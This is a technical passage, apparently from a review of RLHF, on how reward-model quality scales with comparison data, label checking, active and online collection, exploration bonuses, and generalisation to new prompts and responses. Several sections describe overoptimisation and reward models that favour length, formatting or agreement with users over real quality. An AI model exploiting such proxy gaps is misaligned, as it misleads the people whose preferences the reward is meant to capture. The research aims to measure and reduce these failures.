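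Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can get close to the limit by taking about √(2n) responses and comparing every pair once, which uses at most n comparisons. If the labels are noiseless, these comparisons rank all the responses. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the suitable ones at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and picks the highest-ranked. Choosing the best of s responses instead of a random one adds at most log s to the KL divergence, so the policy stays within its budget. When K and p√n are large, the gain is about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2n))}). Since log √n is half of log n, this is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, ranking responses by their share of wins gives the same rate of growth but may take more comparisons.

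Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pn). A smaller K misses some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. If K grows one-for-one with log n, ten times as many comparisons would justify adding about 2.3 to K. However, the values of K implied by the upper limit and by the achievable scheme differ by a factor of two, so the theory does not determine how large K should be. The model also does not explain why the gold reward falls. If the proxy gives each response its expected reward given the labels, a larger K can never lower the true reward and the gain levels off, but this is not guaranteed for trained reward models.

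The limit from n also depends on the rewards being independent, so that comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models are useful because they can score responses that nobody has compared. If the reward were linear in a few features, a few thousand comparisons might determine it well enough to score any response, and the gain would depend mainly on K. The theory represents generalisation only through p. The square root comes from assuming that rewards are normally distributed. If rewards had an exponential upper tail, the best response would improve like log n, and if there were a highest possible reward, the gain would eventually stop growing.

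### Testing the law

Because the theory is so simplified, the evidence for the law is mostly experimental. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and generated 600 responses to each with a 4-billion-parameter model. Pairing these responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained each size of proxy on ten datasets, the smallest with 600 comparisons, and tested it on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached for N up to 8,192, where the KL divergence is about 8.

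They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by the formula for π⋆ in the first section. In some runs they drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always preferring the response with the higher gold reward, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak reward that each curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

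| Proxy, labels and method | √(log n) | log n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment rules out growth like n or √n over this range, but √(log n) and log n are hard to tell apart. Statistical tests favoured √(log n) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but found no significant difference for the smallest proxy. If a √(log n) curve and a log n curve agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. They are still fairly close at 300 million comparisons, where the rise since 600 would be 1.8 times the rise at 300,000 under √(log n) and 2.1 times under log n, compared with 33 times under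 √n. The conclusion that returns diminish quickly is therefore better supported than the exact formula.

Each fitted curve also includes a free constant, so the factor of 1.4 is a theoretical prediction, not a measured result. The researchers did not fit how the best K changes with n, so their advice about the budget is largely untested. They also did not train any policies, since best-of-N and tilting only select or reweight responses from the original model. The gold rewards were not normally distributed for the four prompts they examined, so the curve fits reasonably well even where the normality assumption fails.

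The number of prompts grew from two to 1,000 along with the number of comparisons, so some of the improvement may have come from more varied prompts. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) separated the two effects using 11,000 mathematics questions and labels for whether each solution was correct. For a training set of a given size, more questions produced a better reward model than more solutions per question.

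The law also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead collected labels during training, and matched the results of 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000.

### What larger datasets have achieved

Developers publish little about the human comparisons they buy. Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no developer had released an open model with all its human preference data and an account of how the data was collected. A relatively small contract with a data company costs about $500,000. The largest open datasets are more than ten times the size of InstructGPT's, but most of their data comes from forum votes or AI labels.

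An early formula from Anthropic also implies diminishing returns. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the accuracy of reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons was roughly

0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about one percentage point and doubling the model adds half a point. The formula is less reliable for other data. Reward models trained on comparisons of summaries showed a sharp change in behaviour between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

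In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using votes as labels. As the data grew, the loss fell as a power law on tests of spotting planted errors or irrelevant answers. On questions with a correct answer, the largest model improved consistently but the smallest did not improve at all. On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon stopped falling or even rose at every model size. The researchers suggest that some of these tests favour long or heavily formatted answers, a preference that their models gradually lost. Adjusting for style made the benefit of larger models clearer, but more data still did not help.

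They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three smaller datasets, with and without first training it on the forum votes. The table shows its accuracy, adjusted for style.

| Fine-tuning data | Arena users' choices, without / with votes | Mathematics, without / with votes | Harmlessness, without / with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 63.3% / 64.9% | 70.7% / 76.0% | 72.7% / 74.0% |
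| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 63.2% / 63.9% | 72.1% / 75.7% | 69.7% / 70.9% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 66.2% / 66.8% | 76.6% / 80.4% | 62.9% / 63.8% |

The largest dataset has over a hundred times as many pairs as the smallest, but a model trained on it predicts Arena users' choices only about three points better and harmlessness ten points worse. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in who labelled them, so size alone may not explain these results. Still, a large dataset can be worse than a small one for a particular purpose. The forum votes helped most in mathematics, where using them with 7,000 fine-tuning pairs worked nearly as well as using 800,000 pairs without them.

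Policy training also uses unlabelled prompts, but adding more of them does not correct the reward model's errors. In a run with more than 200,000 such prompts, Hou and colleagues found that results on mathematics and coding improved quickly and then levelled off, although the learned reward kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the final model worse. More comparisons might improve the reward model in such cases.

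### Quantity against label quality

Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of data quality before choosing StackExchange. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Its score on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, was 76.7% with StackExchange data, 66.1% with Quora data and 59.5% with Reddit data. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 75.0%, so the quality of the answers and votes seems to have mattered more than the range of topics.

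For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million after checking them. People verified a small part of the data using search engines and other tools. Language models guided by those human labels, together with reward models, then filtered and relabelled the rest. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, while adding more checked pairs continued to help. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

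How people checked the labels made a large difference. Starting from an average benchmark score of 71.0, the researchers compared three procedures:

- Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points.
- Adding notes on the task and what a good answer needed raised it by 1.1 points.
- The full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it by 3.2 points.

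The annotators labelled a different subset of the data under each procedure. Before this labelling, reward models trained on those subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to be. In a separate test, filtering by language models without human guidance added only 0.1 points.

Reversing the labels that the checks had found to be wrong and adding those discarded pairs to the training data raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. A label known to be wrong is still useful, because reversing it gives the same information as a correct label.

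These results suggest that checking labels is a better use of effort than adding millions of unchecked pairs. They are consistent with the square-root-logarithmic law, which still held when a third of the labels changed, because those changes were independent and fell mostly on pairs with similar gold rewards. But unchecked public data can contain systematic errors, such as a preference for longer answers, and adding more data of the same kind will reinforce them.

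Most of these comparisons measure accuracy on fixed pairs, which does not reliably predict how much the policy improves. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used their verdicts to train story-writing policies. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than verdict-only judges. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy according to a gold judge. Some partly trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than their more accurate final versions. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself made the policies worse.

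### What a simulated rater leaves out

These experiments use a gold reward model to define the true reward, so they cannot detect that model's own errors. Gao and colleagues point out that this excludes any gap between the labels and what people want, as when a rater picks an answer that only appears to meet the request. Optimisation can widen that gap while the gold reward keeps rising.

The gold model may also be unreliable on responses from a heavily optimised policy, which are the ones that matter most. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but that figure does not establish how well it judges stories from such a policy. If the gold model and the proxy share a weakness, such as scoring confident prose too highly, a policy that exploits it will raise both scores, and the experiment will understate overoptimisation.

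A single gold model also has no differing values, so these experiments leave out the problems of pooling labels from raters who disagree.

Simulated labels also keep the same quality from the first to the 300,000th, while the quality of human labels often varies because instructions change and annotators need time to learn the task. Lambert notes that developers expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches, so they can pay for many more comparisons than they use.

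## Choosing which comparisons to collect

Buying ten times as many comparisons may improve a policy only modestly, so a developer also has reason to learn more from each one. The developer can choose which two responses a rater sees, which policy generates them and who rates them.

### Optimal design

In the linear reward model, a comparison with feature difference u adds p(1 − p)uuᵀ to the information matrix I. A D-optimal design is a set of comparisons that maximises the determinant of I. With two weights to estimate, it therefore minimises the area of their joint confidence region, which is proportional to 1/√det I.

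Suppose the reward depends on accuracy and brevity, with estimated weights of 1 and 0. Raters have made 90 comparisons between responses one unit apart in accuracy and 10 between responses one unit apart in brevity. The information matrix is diagonal, with entries 90 × 0.197 = 17.7 and 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so its determinant is 44. An even split would have given a determinant of 123 and a confidence region 40% smaller.

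Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) uᵀI⁻¹u.

The term uᵀI⁻¹u is the squared standard error of the predicted reward gap. The best next pair is therefore one that has an uncertain reward gap and that raters find hard to choose between.

| Next pair | Difference in accuracy, brevity | p | Increase in determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs in accuracy | 1, 0 | 0.73 | 1.1% |
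| Differs in brevity | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Differs in both | 1, 1 | 0.73 | 9.0% |
| One response far more accurate | 4, 1 | 0.98 | 2.3% |
| Nearly identical | 0, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1% |

The formula needs p, which depends on the weights the developer is trying to learn, so the quality of the design depends on the current estimates. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have not fully studied how well such local approximations work for deep networks. The determinant also does not reflect which weights matter for the policy, so a developer could use many labels to estimate the value of brevity precisely when every good response is equally brief.

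### Choosing the rater

Raters differ in how informative their labels are. In the earlier model where rater j has reliability κ_j, and assuming the developer knows κ_j, one label on a reward gap Δ carries information

κ_j² p(1 − p), where p = σ(κ_jΔ).

For a gap of 1, a comparison provides 0.06 units of information from a rater with κ = 0.5, 0.42 from one with κ = 2, and 0.17 from one with κ = 5. The rater with κ = 5 is the most reliable but provides less information than the one with κ = 2, because someone who nearly always picks the better response reveals the order but little about the size of the gap. For a gap of 0.2, the rater with κ = 5 provides about five times as much information as the one with κ = 2. A developer should therefore save the most reliable raters for comparisons with small gaps.

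Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the comparison and the rater together, including a D-optimal one that lets a rater's reliability vary with the type of prompt. These methods assume that all raters share one reward. If raters have different values, a rater with minority views will look unreliable, and the method may stop selecting them.

### Collecting from the current policy

A simpler approach is to keep collecting comparisons between responses from the policy as it trains. In the two-response example from the section on fixed datasets, the better response has a reward higher by 1, but the starting policy gives it a probability of 0.001. As a result, 18,500 comparisons yield only 37 useful labels.

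Suppose the gap estimated from those labels is 0.6, about one standard error too low. At β = 0.1, the updated policy gives the better response a probability of 0.29, and 41% of its pairs contain both responses. Even with this rough estimate, the next 1,000 comparisons yield about 410 useful labels. Getting as many from the starting policy would take about 205,000 comparisons.

In a result from January 2026, Kim and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. They analyse online DPO in which each round draws n new pairs from the current policy, then fits DPO to them with the original reference policy. Let r_k be the distance between the policy's weights and the optimal weights before round k, and let C(r) be the worst coverage constant for any policy within distance r of the optimum. With high probability,

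r²_{k+1} ≤ c · C(r_k)/n,

where c depends on the number of features and the scale of the rewards, and contains a logarithm of n. As r_k falls, C(r_k) falls towards 1, which makes the next error smaller still. If n exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R), where R is the initial distance, the part of the error due to the poor start shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The remaining error depends on the batch size in the usual way.

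To bring the weights within ε of the optimum, offline DPO needs at least on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons, and online DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) log(R/ε). The next table uses R = 10, β = 0.1 and C(R) = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and omits constants and the number of features.

| Target ε | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million |

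With online collection, poor coverage still requires extra comparisons, but this requirement is added once per round instead of being multiplied by 1/ε². The first batch must still be large enough to include the rare good responses. Kim and colleagues suggest that large batches are most useful at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the aim is precision. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and an optimal policy that is log-linear in fixed features.

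They also combine online collection with optimal design. Half the comparisons come from the current policy and half from a fixed design that limits the largest prediction variance over all prompts and responses. This combination removes the coverage factor and needs only two rounds. But computing the design means solving an optimisation problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for open-ended text.

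In their experiments, online DPO kept improving over several rounds. With Llama 3 8B and a reward model judging each pair, online DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% before training to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds. Offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes over fixed data. In a summarisation test, offline DPO trained for five passes on the pairs from the first online round and soon stopped improving. Online DPO used newly labelled pairs in every round, so it had five times as many labels by the end. The test therefore shows that fresh pairs are better than repeated ones, but not how much better they are than the same number of additional offline pairs.

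### Deliberate exploration

Sampling from the current policy is passive exploration, because nothing directs the policy towards responses it rarely gives. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, construct a problem with two responses in which online DPO can miss the better one for ½exp(1/(8β)) rounds of one comparison each. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. Comparisons of the common response with itself have the same DPO loss under every policy, so they don't change the policy.

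Their method, XPO, adds one term to the loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other, ỹ. XPO then minimises

DPO loss + α Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ),

where α sets the strength of the exploration bonus. The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already gives, which moves probability to other responses unless the comparisons count against them.

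The term also makes the policy optimistic about rewards. From the first section, an optimal policy satisfies

β log(π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β log Z,

and β log Z is the highest achievable value of the penalised objective. A policy that gives the reference policy's responses a low probability therefore implies that much higher rewards are available elsewhere. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO favours the one with the most optimistic implied reward. If the optimism is justified, the policy earns a high reward, and if not, the next comparisons help to correct it. Value-incentivized preference optimization for fixed datasets uses the same term with the opposite sign, since a developer who cannot collect more data should be pessimistic.

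XPO's shortfall after T rounds is at most of order e^(2R)√(C_cov/T), ignoring logarithmic and polynomial factors, where R is now the range of rewards. The coverability C_cov measures how well the best possible data source could cover all the policies under consideration. When there are only two possible responses, C_cov is at most 2, however rarely the reference policy gives the better one. The bound therefore avoids the factor exp(1/β), but it still grows exponentially with the reward range.

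On Llama 3 8B, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without the bonus. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can move such scores by 3 or 4 points, so the difference is only weak evidence that the bonus helps.

**Removing the exponential factor.** In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the factor to comparisons with a much worse response. Suppose the rewards of two responses exceed that of a typical response from the reference policy by 5 and 6. The two responses are preferred to the typical one 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so telling them apart from these comparisons takes about 4,000 labels for each, whereas comparing them directly takes about 37 labels.

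Their method, SE-POPO, therefore improves the opponent in stages. In each stage, the opponent is a fixed policy that writes the second response, and the exploration bonus favours policies with a high predicted win rate against it. The resulting policy becomes the opponent for the next stage. Even against a poor opponent, a stage can raise the reward by a constant amount, so about R stages produce an opponent close to the best response. Once the policy's response is at most 1 unit of reward better than the opponent's, any shortfall in reward is at most 20R times the shortfall in win probability.

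The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy then grows like R⁷, whereas XPO's bound implies growth like e^(4R). At R = 5, these factors are about 78,000 and 490 million, ignoring constants. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in fixed features and that β is very small.

The practical version of SE-POPO leaves out part of the bonus because computing it would require slow sampling during training. After three rounds, its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO, with the training reward model as judge. Its lead was larger on AlpacaEval 2, where it scored 40.1%, compared with 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO, although both exploration methods produced slightly longer responses than DPO. In a separate test of DPO without a bonus, taking both responses from the current policy gave a 91.2% win rate after three rounds.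 Replacing one with a response from the reference policy gave 89.4%, which is consistent with the argument about poor opponents.

**Matching the bonus to the comparisons.** Optimism can be inefficient even with a good opponent. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example in which the bonus favours two responses because their rewards relative to a third are uncertain. The algorithm then compares the two with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty, and it can keep doing this for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measuring optimism relative to the current policy. Their guarantee is polynomial in all the problem's parameters, but it covers only a finite list of responses to a single prompt.

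### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a method without a bonus can also learn efficiently. In each round, the method fits the reward by maximum likelihood, then samples one response from the policy that is optimal for that reward and the other from the reference policy. Over T rounds, the total shortfall in the penalised objective grows only like log T.

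"Greedy" here means that the method trusts the fitted reward. It doesn't always choose the highest-scoring response, because the KL penalty keeps the policy random. For rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal policy's probability for any response is between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times the reference policy's probability. The reference policy's responses therefore cover everything that the optimal policy might give, and the method keeps collecting them.

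This does not contradict Xie and colleagues' result, because Wu and colleagues' bound contains the factor e^(1/β).

| β | Rounds for which online DPO can fail | Factor in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Result does not apply | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 490 million |
| 0.02 | 260 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

If β is fixed and T is large enough, greedy sampling learns quickly and the bonus is unnecessary. If β is small and the reference policy rarely gives the best response, the logarithmic rate may not appear within any realistic number of labels. Greedy sampling did nearly as well as optimism in Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used β = 1 and six possible responses, but it should work in that setting under both theories.

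### Google DeepMind's experiment

The largest measured gain comes from an experiment that Asghari and colleagues published at Google DeepMind in March 2026. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as the rater. They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Training | Pair shown to the rater |
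|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | Once, after all the labels | Random |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest policy | From scratch after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Random two of 16 responses |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | After every 64 labels | The most informative two of 16 |

To model uncertainty, the fourth algorithm adds 100 small reward predictors to the reward model, all using the main network's features. Each predictor is the sum of the main reward estimate, a fixed random network and a network trained on the labels. The random networks make the predictors disagree at first, and training reduces the disagreement where there is enough data. The predictors increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

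For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each predictor estimates the probability that the rater will prefer the first response in each pair, and the algorithm selects the pair for which these estimates vary most. Suppose two predictors estimate the reward gap (first response minus second) at −1 and 1 for one pair, and at 4 and 6 for another. The estimated gaps differ by 2 in both cases, but the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73 for the first pair and 0.98 and almost 1 for the second, so the algorithm would choose the first pair.

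This rule also avoids pairs that differ only in wording. The model gave 16 answers when asked whether a passage about water in food was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

**The affirmative nudge.** For a response y compared with y′, the policy update multiplies the gradient of log π(y|x) by

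p(y ≻ y′) − ½ + ε,

where p comes from the reward model and ε is a small positive number, the affirmative nudge. The update also includes a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters. Without the nudge, the two responses in a pair receive equal and opposite signals. If p = 0.6, these are 0.10 and −0.10, and a nudge of 0.05 would change them to 0.15 and −0.05. One likely reason this helps is that pushing a response's probability down does not control where the probability goes, so repeated negative updates can make the model produce worse text.

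The ablations suggest that several parts of the method matter:

- Without the nudge, online RLHF improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint limited the damage but gave a lower win rate.
- Updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than online RLHF.
- Choosing informative pairs improved on online RLHF with random pairs. The uncertainty model used a more complex output network, but adding such a network to the other algorithms did not help them.

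Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The tenfold gain should be attributed to the whole method, because the offline baseline lacked both the nudge and the extra policy updates on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses.

The 1,000-fold gain at a million labels is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b) to each algorithm's win rate, with constants a and b, and predicted that offline RLHF would need a billion labels to match a million online ones. A billion is 5,000 times the size of the largest offline dataset they tested. The two reported gains imply that the number of offline labels needed grows roughly as the number of online labels raised to the power 2.2. If the exponent were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

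The simulated rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the learner assumes, so the task is easier than real data collection. The same simulator also calculates the final win rate, so the experiment misses the same problems as the gold-reward tests in the previous section. With real raters, collecting 20,000 labels and updating after every 64 would require over 300 successive rounds of waiting for labels.

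### Why adaptive collection can escape the square-root-logarithmic law

Aouad and colleagues' law assumes that the developer draws all the pairs from a fixed distribution of responses, without knowing their rewards. An adaptive method can use its first labels to change that distribution.

If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best of 100 responses is on average 2.5s above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9s above it. If a developer could identify the best of 100 and train the policy until its average reward matched that response's, with the same spread as before, the best of 100 new responses would be on average 5.0s above the original mean. Two rounds of 100 responses would therefore produce a higher best reward than one round of 10,000. In practice, the spread is likely to shrink, and training may not raise the average that far.

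The law's other limit, s√(2K), still applies, so a gain of 5.0s requires a KL divergence K of at least 12.5. Asghari and colleagues' penalty moves with the policy, so it does not set the policy's total distance from the starting model.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Frequent updates are easier if a language model labels the comparisons, but a policy trained this way learns the AI judge's preferences. Adding labels or judges reduces random error but does not remove a bias the judges share, as in Shi and colleagues' analysis of imperfect raters.

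Xia and colleagues' version of DPO, described in the section on reference policies, uses a small set of human labels to correct this bias. Let h be the difference in implicit reward between two responses, and let z_A and z_H be 1 if the AI judge and the human, respectively, prefer the first. Changing the label from z_H to z_A changes the DPO loss by (z_H − z_A)h, so the corrected loss is

average DPO loss on AI-labelled pairs − average of (z_H − z_A)h on human-labelled pairs.

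If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample from the same source, the second term removes the judge's bias on average, whatever form the bias takes.

How much this helps depends on how well the AI judge predicts individual human labels. Suppose a developer has the simpler task of estimating how often a new policy beats an old one. Humans prefer the new policy in 55% of pairs, but the AI judge prefers it in 62%. The developer has both human and AI labels for 500 pairs, and only AI labels for another 10,000. The table shows how many human labels would give the same precision without any AI labels.

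| Agreement between AI and human | Full correction | AI labels given the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 790 | 940 |
| 73% | 450 | 620 |

In the second row, the AI judge agrees with a human about as often as InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another. The full correction is still less precise than the 500 human labels alone, because each correction contains the noise in both labels. Multiplying the AI labels by a weight below 1 in both terms reduces this noise and keeps the estimate unbiased. Even then, the 10,000 AI labels are worth only 120 human labels.

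The correction to the loss is linear in h, so a large network could lower the corrected loss without limit if it can change h on the human-labelled pairs alone. Training such a network therefore requires regularisation or early stopping.

The Skywork-Reward-V2 results in the previous section support spending some of the budget on human labelling. But that project used human labels to guide AI relabelling, so it did not test whether the statistical correction removes bias.

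A developer can also choose which pairs people label, for example by selecting more of the pairs on which several AI judges disagree. The human-labelled pairs are then no longer a simple random sample. Dividing each pair's correction by its probability of selection adjusts for this, as long as every pair has some chance of selection.

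## How learned preferences carry over to new prompts and responses

However a developer chooses the comparisons, the reward model will mostly score text that no rater has judged. A reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts, for example, might have to score

- summaries of other Reddit posts by the same writers,
- summaries of newspaper articles,
- the original summaries in different words or another language,
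- summaries from a stronger language model.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) calls a change in the prompts a prompt shift and a change in the source of the responses a response shift. Either can happen before anyone optimises a policy against the reward, and that optimisation shifts the responses further. The raters' standards stay the same in all these cases, unlike when learned preferences are transferred from one group of people to another.

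Researchers usually measure this kind of generalisation by accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score.

### Margin and connectivity

A reward model can rank new responses less accurately even if its errors stay the same size. Suppose its estimates of reward gaps have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. It then ranks two responses wrongly about once in 30,000 pairs if the true gap between them is 2, but 27% of the time if the gap is 0.3. Two responses from a strong language model are often both good, with only a small gap between them, so a reward model that did well on a weaker model's responses may do much worse on these.

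Pukdee and colleagues call the true gap the margin, and combine it with a measure of how well the comparisons constrain the reward on the test responses. This second quantity, connectivity, is

λ = min over f and g of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var[f − g],

where f and g are any two reward functions that the model can express. The numerator is the average squared difference between the reward gaps they assign to the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Connectivity is low when two reward functions nearly agree on the compared pairs but disagree widely on the test responses, because the comparisons then do little to determine which of them is right.

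Suppose the reward depends on clarity and brevity, and test responses vary independently in both, with variance 1. The two responses in a comparison differ by one unit in clarity 99% of the time and by one unit in brevity the other 1%. Two reward functions that differ only in their weight on brevity then score only 1% of the compared pairs differently, so λ = 0.01. If the comparisons were split evenly between clarity and brevity, λ would be 0.5.

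Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mean squared error in the test gaps is at most C/λ, where C grows with the complexity of the reward model and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. At most a share C/(k²λ) of test pairs can then have an error larger than k. Every pair with a true gap of at least k and a smaller error is in the right order. Omitting constants, this gives

accuracy ≥ Pr(|Δ*| ≥ k) − C/(k²λ)

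for any k, where Δ* is the true gap. If C/λ is 0.04 and 80% of test pairs have gaps of at least 1, the bound guarantees an accuracy of 76%. With a quarter of the connectivity, it guarantees only 64%.

In the synthetic data, low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Changing the mix of losing responses to raise connectivity helped when the true gaps were large but made little difference when they were small.

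They also computed both quantities for real datasets. For each of four datasets, they trained a linear reward on 10,000 comparisons, using fixed features from Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on UltraFeedback. A Skywork reward model, not people, supplied the test labels.

| Training data | Margin of the learned reward | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
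| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Connectivity can explain why SHP transferred better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF despite its smaller margin, and the margin can explain why UltraFeedback did better than SHP despite lower connectivity. But neither explains why PKU-SafeRLHF did at least as well as HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. With two explanatory quantities and only four datasets, almost any ranking would also be fairly easy to explain.

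The theory assumes that the training and test data share one true reward, which is doubtful here. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, so their raters may have rewarded behaviour such as cautious refusal that matters less for UltraFeedback's general requests. More connectivity would not correct that difference.

### Cues that accompany quality

Suppose raters care only about quality, but in every pair they see, the better response is one unit higher in quality and one unit longer. Three rewards then fit the data equally well: one with weight 1 on quality, one with weight 1 on length, and one with weight ½ on each. Connectivity is zero, and no number of such comparisons can separate the three. On a new pair in which the better response is one unit higher in quality but one unit shorter, its reward minus the other response's is 1, −1 and 0, respectively.

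Even though real datasets contain pairs in which the shorter response is better, more data does not stop a reward model from relying on length if it estimates quality poorly. Suppose its estimate of quality identifies the better response in 70% of pairs and length does so in 80%, with independent errors. When the two conflict, length is right 63% of the time, so the most accurate reward model always follows length. On new responses whose length is unrelated to their quality, its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, whereas the estimate of quality alone would still be right 70% of the time.

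Formatting and agreement with the user can work in the same way. If users are usually right, agreeing with them is a good predictor of a correct answer, but it fails when a user is wrong. Raters may also like long, well-formatted or agreeable responses for their own sake. Since labels come without reasons, researchers have to vary one feature while holding the others fixed, or ask raters for their reasons, to tell these cases apart.

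RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, varies style and content separately. In its hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes RM-Bench as a test of sensitivity to subtle changes in content and robustness to style. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compares several reward models on RM-Bench and the older RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs.

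| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reward training | 78.1% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Bradley–Terry | 86.3% | 84.6% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, PaTaRM | 84.3% | 82.8% | 74.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5% | 89.0% | 46.6% |

Bradley–Terry training raised accuracy on the easy pairs and lowered it on the hard ones, as one would expect if the model had learned to rely on style. The Skywork model scored highest on RewardBench, some of which may have been in its training data, but scored below chance on the hard pairs. However, part of Qwen3-8B's drop on the hard pairs could come from a change of format, because the untrained model writes out a judgement before giving its verdict, while the Bradley–Terry version outputs a number directly.

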